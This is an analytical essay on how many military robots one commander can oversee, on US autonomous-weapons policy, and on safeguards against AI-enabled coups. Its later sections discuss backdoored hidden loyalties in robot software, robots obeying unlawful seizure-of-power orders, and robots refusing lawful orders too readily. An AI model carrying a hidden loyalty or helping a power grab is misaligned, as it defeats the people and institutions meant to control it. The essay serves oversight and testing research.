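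The commanders struggled most when they couldn't delegate. In one shift, the dispatcher would assign real and simulated drones to the same order. A real drone taking off at the wrong moment could have injured the safety crew, so the commander had to pick out simulated drones one by one and felt "red lined". In another shift, the team kept issuing orders even though the robots' position reports arrived at least half a minute late, which the commander described as "flying blind".

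### How many robots one person can manage

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out. A rough estimate is

fan-out = (time a robot can work alone ÷ time it needs attention) + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 7, because the person has time to deal with six other robots while the first one works.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the robots need help one at a time and that the person can switch between them instantly. If the person takes five seconds to work out what each robot has been doing, the attention time rises to 15 seconds and the fan-out falls to 5. Requests that arrive together form a queue, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut.

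A fan-out of 100, with ten seconds of attention per robot, would require each robot to work alone for 990 seconds, or 16.5 minutes. The drones at Fort Campbell could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on one battery, so the commander would check each one briefly about once per flight. Commanding robots in groups can also raise the fan-out. If a 30-second order keeps a group of ten robots busy for five minutes, one person can manage 11 groups, or 110 robots.

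Either kind of delegation leaves the commander knowing less about each robot. Suppose the robots each make one important choice a minute and the commander divides their time equally among them.

| Robots | Commander's attention per robot in an hour | Time to check each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 minutes 34 seconds | 8.6 seconds |
| 20 | 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 100 | 36 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

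A commander can leave most choices to the robot, such as which side of a tree to fly past, but choices about force need careful judgement. If each of 100 robots finds a possible target every ten minutes, the commander faces 600 of these decisions an hour, and at a minute each can make only 60. So the same person might direct the movements of 100 robots but judge the targets of only ten. Software or other people have to make the other 540 decisions, unless the commander approves them without looking. A sensible limit on robots per commander therefore depends on what the commander has to decide, and a swarm that only searches buildings can be much larger than one that shoots.

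### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. A commander could therefore exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and kind of target, then activate 100 robots and leave each engagement to them.

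In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to attack, without announcing the change. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new doctrine envisages moving from systems in which a person initiates each action to systems in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors them. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", though these raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

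The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But that future would shift people to monitoring, which Bainbridge found they do badly, and at a fan-out of 100 they would have a fraction of a second for each choice. Outsiders also can't read the new doctrine, because the latest public version dates from 2018.

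In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. That deadline fell in early September, so the Pentagon may already have replaced the directive's 2023 wording.

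Some in Congress want firmer limits. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A Senate panel then approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to a July headline from the Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A law would be harder for a defence secretary to change than a directive, though "authority" could prove as open to interpretation as "appropriate".

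### A new command for autonomous warfare

In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, opened a $100 million prize competition for "orchestrator" software. The software would turn a commander's plain-language instructions into tasks for many different vehicles, doing much of what the commander at Fort Campbell did by hand.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Owen West took leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit to lead the planning, known as Project Agincourt. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which West and his deputy promised a first operational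 capability by 1 October 2027. They planned to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January.

The approved mission is mainly to build and sustain unmanned forces with industry and the rest of the military, although the name suggests one officer directing every robot in battle. Most of the money for buying robots appears likely to stay with the army, navy and other services, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Even so, a headquarters that sets common software, training and testing could shape how every unit's robots behave, much as whoever wrote the token program could in the corridor example.

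Congress has some say over the command. The president can create it alone but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate has to confirm the commander. National Law Review says the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. A Senate committee has proposed a similar robotics command with narrower purchasing powers, in a bill that still needed House agreement. West and his deputy wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegating them would keep the project on schedule, but it would also let the Pentagon assemble part of the command before lawmakers had agreed on its powers.

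### Soldiers can refuse an order

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. People who attempt a coup today need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who may refuse. If machines do that work, this cooperation is no longer needed. Leaders might openly make the machines loyal to themselves, someone might build in a hidden loyalty during development, or a few people might keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

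Applied to military robots, the argument needs four premises:

1. Refusal by ordinary people is a real obstacle to seizing power.
2. Robots can do enough of those people's work to make their refusal harmless.
3. The robots will carry out an unlawful order from whoever controls them.
4. Courts, legislators and the rest of the armed forces can't regain control in time.

Soldiers have sometimes stopped leaders from using force by refusing orders, but not always. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but his superiors replaced him and the army went in. Refusal works best when it spreads faster than commanders can find replacements. Robots would weaken this check even if they replaced only some soldiers,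 because a leader could use them for the orders that people were most likely to refuse.

The second premise is weaker for now. At Fort Campbell, people changed the batteries and maintained the network, and they had to walk through the launch area with a device that revived drones the enemy markers had "neutralised". A commander whose drones need fresh batteries every 10 to 20 minutes still depends on people who can stop supplying them. But automating the charging is a fairly ordinary engineering task, and soldiers who handle batteries may not know what the drones are about to do.

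Unitree's robot dogs give some support to the idea that robots could be secretly controlled. They had an undocumented channel that stayed open long after the first public warning, though there is no evidence that Unitree meant to seize anything. A hidden loyalty in a learned controller would be much harder to find than such a channel.

### Lawful orders, shared keys and outside inspectors

Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with an unlawful seizure of power, as a conscientious soldier would. This is hard for a robot that only knows part of the situation. An identically worded order to surround the parliament building could be lawful protection from terrorists or the first step in a coup. A robot that refused too readily might leave the legislators undefended.

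A cruder limit would be easier to verify. A robot's weapons could stay locked while it was in its own country unless a second authority, such as a court or a legislative committee, released them. The robot would then need to check only its location and whether it had received a valid release. Someone could still feed it false position data. Someone could also install an update that removed the lock, so the second authority would have to approve updates too.

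Dividing command is meant to ensure that no single person can use the whole force. A mild version of this occurred in the last shift that Adams and colleagues studied at Fort Campbell, when two commanders shared 140 physical robots, one taking the west side of the town and the other the east. The first found the work easier, but the second found it harder, partly because he had to work out whether events near the boundary were due to his own orders or his colleague's. The software's log didn't identify which of them had given an order, so if a robot had hurt somebody, an investigator would have had to work out who was responsible from video and memory. Dividing command makes an audit harder unless the log records who gave each order.

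Outside inspectors could examine the software for hidden loyalties, confirm that the robots run the version they examined, and read the logs without the commander's permission. Inspectors whom the head of government can dismiss would add little protection, since that person might be the one planning a coup. Secrecy is a reasonable objection to inspection, because an enemy who obtained the findings could learn how to defeat the robots. Inspectors with security clearances who report to both the legislature and a court would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

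### The case for a single commander

Armed forces give each operation one commander because forces under separate commanders can work against each other. Two competent officers could send swarms to the same bridge, one to hold it and the other to destroy it. The confusion at the Fort Campbell boundary was a harmless case of this, between two colleagues who were in the same room and trusted each other.

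Having a single commander also makes it clearer who is to blame. If a strike needed five approvals, each official could claim to have relied on the other four, but a commander with sole power to stop it would not have that excuse.

Requiring a committee's approval can also make a defence too slow. A group of drones approaching at 50 metres per second covers three kilometres in a minute, so a defender who detects it at that distance and needs two minutes to consult a committee will respond too late. The Straits Times reports an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. If a country's safeguards against its own leaders slow its robots down, it could lose its democracy to a neighbour without such safeguards.

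The Pentagon already regards slow approval as dangerous. In a memo signed in September 2026, Hegseth told officials to weigh the risk of delay when they decide whether units may use defences against drones. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The department aims to cut one approval process from months to days or weeks, according to its announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memo shows how a military can keep a veto while making whoever uses it give reasons, but it is only indirect evidence about vetoes in battle, because it concerns permission to field equipment and leaves the rules for using it in action unchanged.

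Arithmetic supports the worry about vetoes. Suppose a release needs all of five people to agree, and each has a 95 per cent chance of answering in time. If their delays are independent, all five will answer in time only 77 per cent of the time. If any three of the five are enough, the figure rises to 99.9 per cent, and a would-be dictator still has to win over three people. But an enemy could cut communications with all five at once, so a real design would need some local authority to defend against an attack in progress.

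One argument for obedient robots is that many coups come from officers who disobey their government. A robot force that accepted orders only through the lawful chain of command could make a coup by generals harder, but a coup by the president easier. Whether a country gains overall depends on which kind of coup it has more reason to fear.

These objections apply most strongly to checks on every engagement, and much less to checks on decisions that take days anyway, such as installing new software, replacing the people who hold the keys or sending armed robots into the country's own capital. A government could require several approvals for those decisions and still give one commander full control of an air-defence swarm within a set area. The hard case is a surprise attack on the capital, when a leader would have both the best reason and the best pretext for deploying the robots at once. Unarmed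 robots and human soldiers would have to defend the city for the first hours, or the order releasing the armed robots would have to expire quickly unless a second authority renewed it.

### Which premises evidence can test

Researchers could test the second premise by repeating the Fort Campbell exercise with ordinary soldiers, jammed communications and as few support staff as possible. They should report how many real robots were working at once and how many targets the commander judged correctly. Replacing the printed codes with actors and ambiguous scenes would make the second figure a meaningful measure of the commander's judgment.

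The third premise can also be tested. Testers could give a robot's command software a mixture of lawful and unlawful orders, including lawful ones that sound suspicious, and count how often it obeys unlawful orders or refuses lawful ones. To test inspection, they could plant a hidden loyalty in some copies of the software and ask inspectors, who don't know which copies are affected, to find it. A failed search would be more informative than a successful one, which would show only that the inspectors can find the kind of loyalty the testers thought of.

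Historians can compare coups in which soldiers refused orders with those in which they obeyed, although the records will be patchy and no past army consisted of robots. The fourth premise is the hardest to test. War games can reveal gaps in the law or in communications, but players who know they are in a game risk nothing by defying a president. Predictions of how real judges and generals would behave with armed robots outside rest mostly on judgement.

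An inspector could count, without an experiment, the people in each robot unit whose refusal would stop it within a day. The inspector could then publish how the count changes over time, even if not the count itself. At Fort Campbell, it would have included everyone who changed the batteries.
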